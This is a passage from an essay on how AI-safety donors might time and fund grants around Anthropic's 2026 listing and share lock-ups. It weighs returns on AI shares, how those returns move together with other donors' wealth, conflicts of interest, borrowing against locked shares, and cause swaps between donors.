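Money was therefore scarcest between December 2026 and about May 2027. A funder with cash in those months could pay for work that the new donors couldn't yet fund. The timing matters most to anyone who accepts the AI Futures Project's forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, since the founders' shares may be restricted until November of that year.

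### What AI shares return, and to whom

Anthropic's recent rise in value shows why MacAskill and Davidson expect high returns. Investors valued the company at 380 billion dollars in February 2026 and at about 1.5 trillion when it listed nine months later. Part of that increase was new investment, so early shareholders gained somewhat less than fourfold. The price has also been erratic. Bankers and investors had discussed a valuation of 2 trillion in October, the first trade on 19 November implied about that much, and TechCrunch later based an estimate on a price about 15 per cent lower.

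A further tenfold gain from the listing price would make Anthropic worth 15 trillion dollars. A hundredfold gain would make it worth 150 trillion, more than the world produces in a year at market exchange rates. Returns at the top of MacAskill and Davidson's range would therefore have to come from smaller companies or from borrowing to invest, both of which raise the chance of losing everything. In the comments under Manifund's post, one reader listed Anthropic and Nvidia as obvious investments that had far outpaced the American share index. Another agreed and owned as many AI shares as he could, but objected to treating future gains as known.

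AI shares tend to pay most when AI comes soon, which is an advantage for a lone saver. But the advantage shrinks when most other donors own the same shares, because the field's funding is then high or low in the same futures as the saver's.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that donors hold 100 billion dollars in AI shares, which grow to 800 billion in a boom and fall to 30 billion in a slump. One billion invested in AI shares remains 1 per cent of the total either way. One billion in ordinary shares grows to 1.28 billion over three years, which is 0.16 per cent of the total in the boom but 4.3 per cent in the slump. If the two futures are equally likely and equally dangerous, the ordinary shares supply an average of 2.2 per cent of the field's money, more than twice as much as the AI shares. The AI shares are the better choice only if the boom matters about four times as much as the slump.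 Someone who thinks a slump removes most of the danger will readily accept that, but someone who expects dangerous AI to arrive after a slump, when donors have lost their fortunes, has a reason to hold ordinary shares.

An alarm could also lower the share price just when savers wanted to sell, for example if an AI system did serious harm and governments halted training. Nobody knows how investors would react, but a fund meant for emergencies shouldn't depend on selling shares at a good price during one.

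Zvi Mowshowitz thinks donors who expect an intelligence explosion soon should spend their philanthropic money as fast as they can. He sees the risk that buying AI shares speeds up AI as a further reason not to hold them. The strength of his point depends on how a donor buys. In the November listing, Anthropic sold about 956 million new shares and expected to receive 79.4 billion dollars, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The company had 69.8 billion dollars in purchases and leases due within twelve months, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, so money invested at the listing helps to pay for the speedup that worries Mowshowitz. Someone who bought the next day paid another shareholder, and helped Anthropic only by raising the price at which it can sell shares in future.

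Either effect is small for most savers. If the funder had invested all $100 million in the listing, it would have supplied about one eight-hundredth of the sum raised. Other buyers would probably have taken those shares, since the company increased the size of the offering and priced it above its original range. The argument is stronger against an investment of tens of billions of dollars, which could change the price.

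A more serious problem may be the donor's conflict of interest. A foundation whose wealth consists of AI shares loses money if governments slow AI down, even when its mission requires a slowdown. The OpenAI Foundation holds nearly all of its 167 billion in such shares. Selling some early would reduce both the conflict and the risk.

### Giving early without selling

Donors who expect their shares to rise, or who aren't yet allowed to sell them, can still give some of the money sooner by borrowing. Suppose a donor has 1 million dollars in AI shares and wants to support a research team now. Selling the shares would pay for the grant but give up any later growth. If the donor instead borrows 1 million at 8 per cent a year, the debt after three years is 1.26 million. If the shares have grown eightfold by then, the donor can repay the loan and still have 6.74 million to give. The early grant has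 then reduced later giving by 1.26 million instead of 8 million.

This weakens the case for saving everything, because MacAskill's expected returns make the loan look cheap. But the loan uses up some of the donor's limited ability to take risks, which the donor could have used to borrow and buy more shares. If the shares fall by 70 per cent, the donor has 300,000 dollars in shares and owes 1.26 million. A lender who holds the shares as security may also force a sale as soon as the price drops.

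Staff whose shares are locked would usually struggle to get such a loan, because lock-up agreements often forbid using shares as security. A foundation with cash could instead pay the research team in December, and the employee would repay the foundation in May. The matching scheme makes this more attractive if its rules allow the repayment to count as a matched gift. One million dollars in shares from a long-serving employee would then bring another $3 million from the company.

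Donors can swap causes without a loan. Suppose an Anthropic employee cares most about alignment but can't give until May 2027, and another donor has 1 million dollars in cash set aside for malaria nets. The cash donor funds the alignment team now, and the employee promises 1.3 million dollars to the malaria charity in May. On Stein-Perlman's figures, the extra 300,000 dollars should be worth paying for the employee, because a dollar for alignment loses about half its value as spending in the field doubles. The malaria charity ends up with more money, but people who needed nets that winter go without. Swaps do less harm when the cash would not have been spent until later.

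Both methods require trusting the promises of people who hold volatile shares, may change their minds, and may give to a donor-advised fund, an account from which the money can reach charities years later. A swap also achieves nothing if the cash donor would have funded the alignment team anyway.

In December 2026, the main advantage of the funder with 100 million dollars was having cash. It could spend 40 million on alignment research before the locked donors could, in return for their promises to put money into a reserve for resilience or AI labour in summer 2027. If one promise in five fails, the funder needs promises worth 50 million to get the 40 million back.
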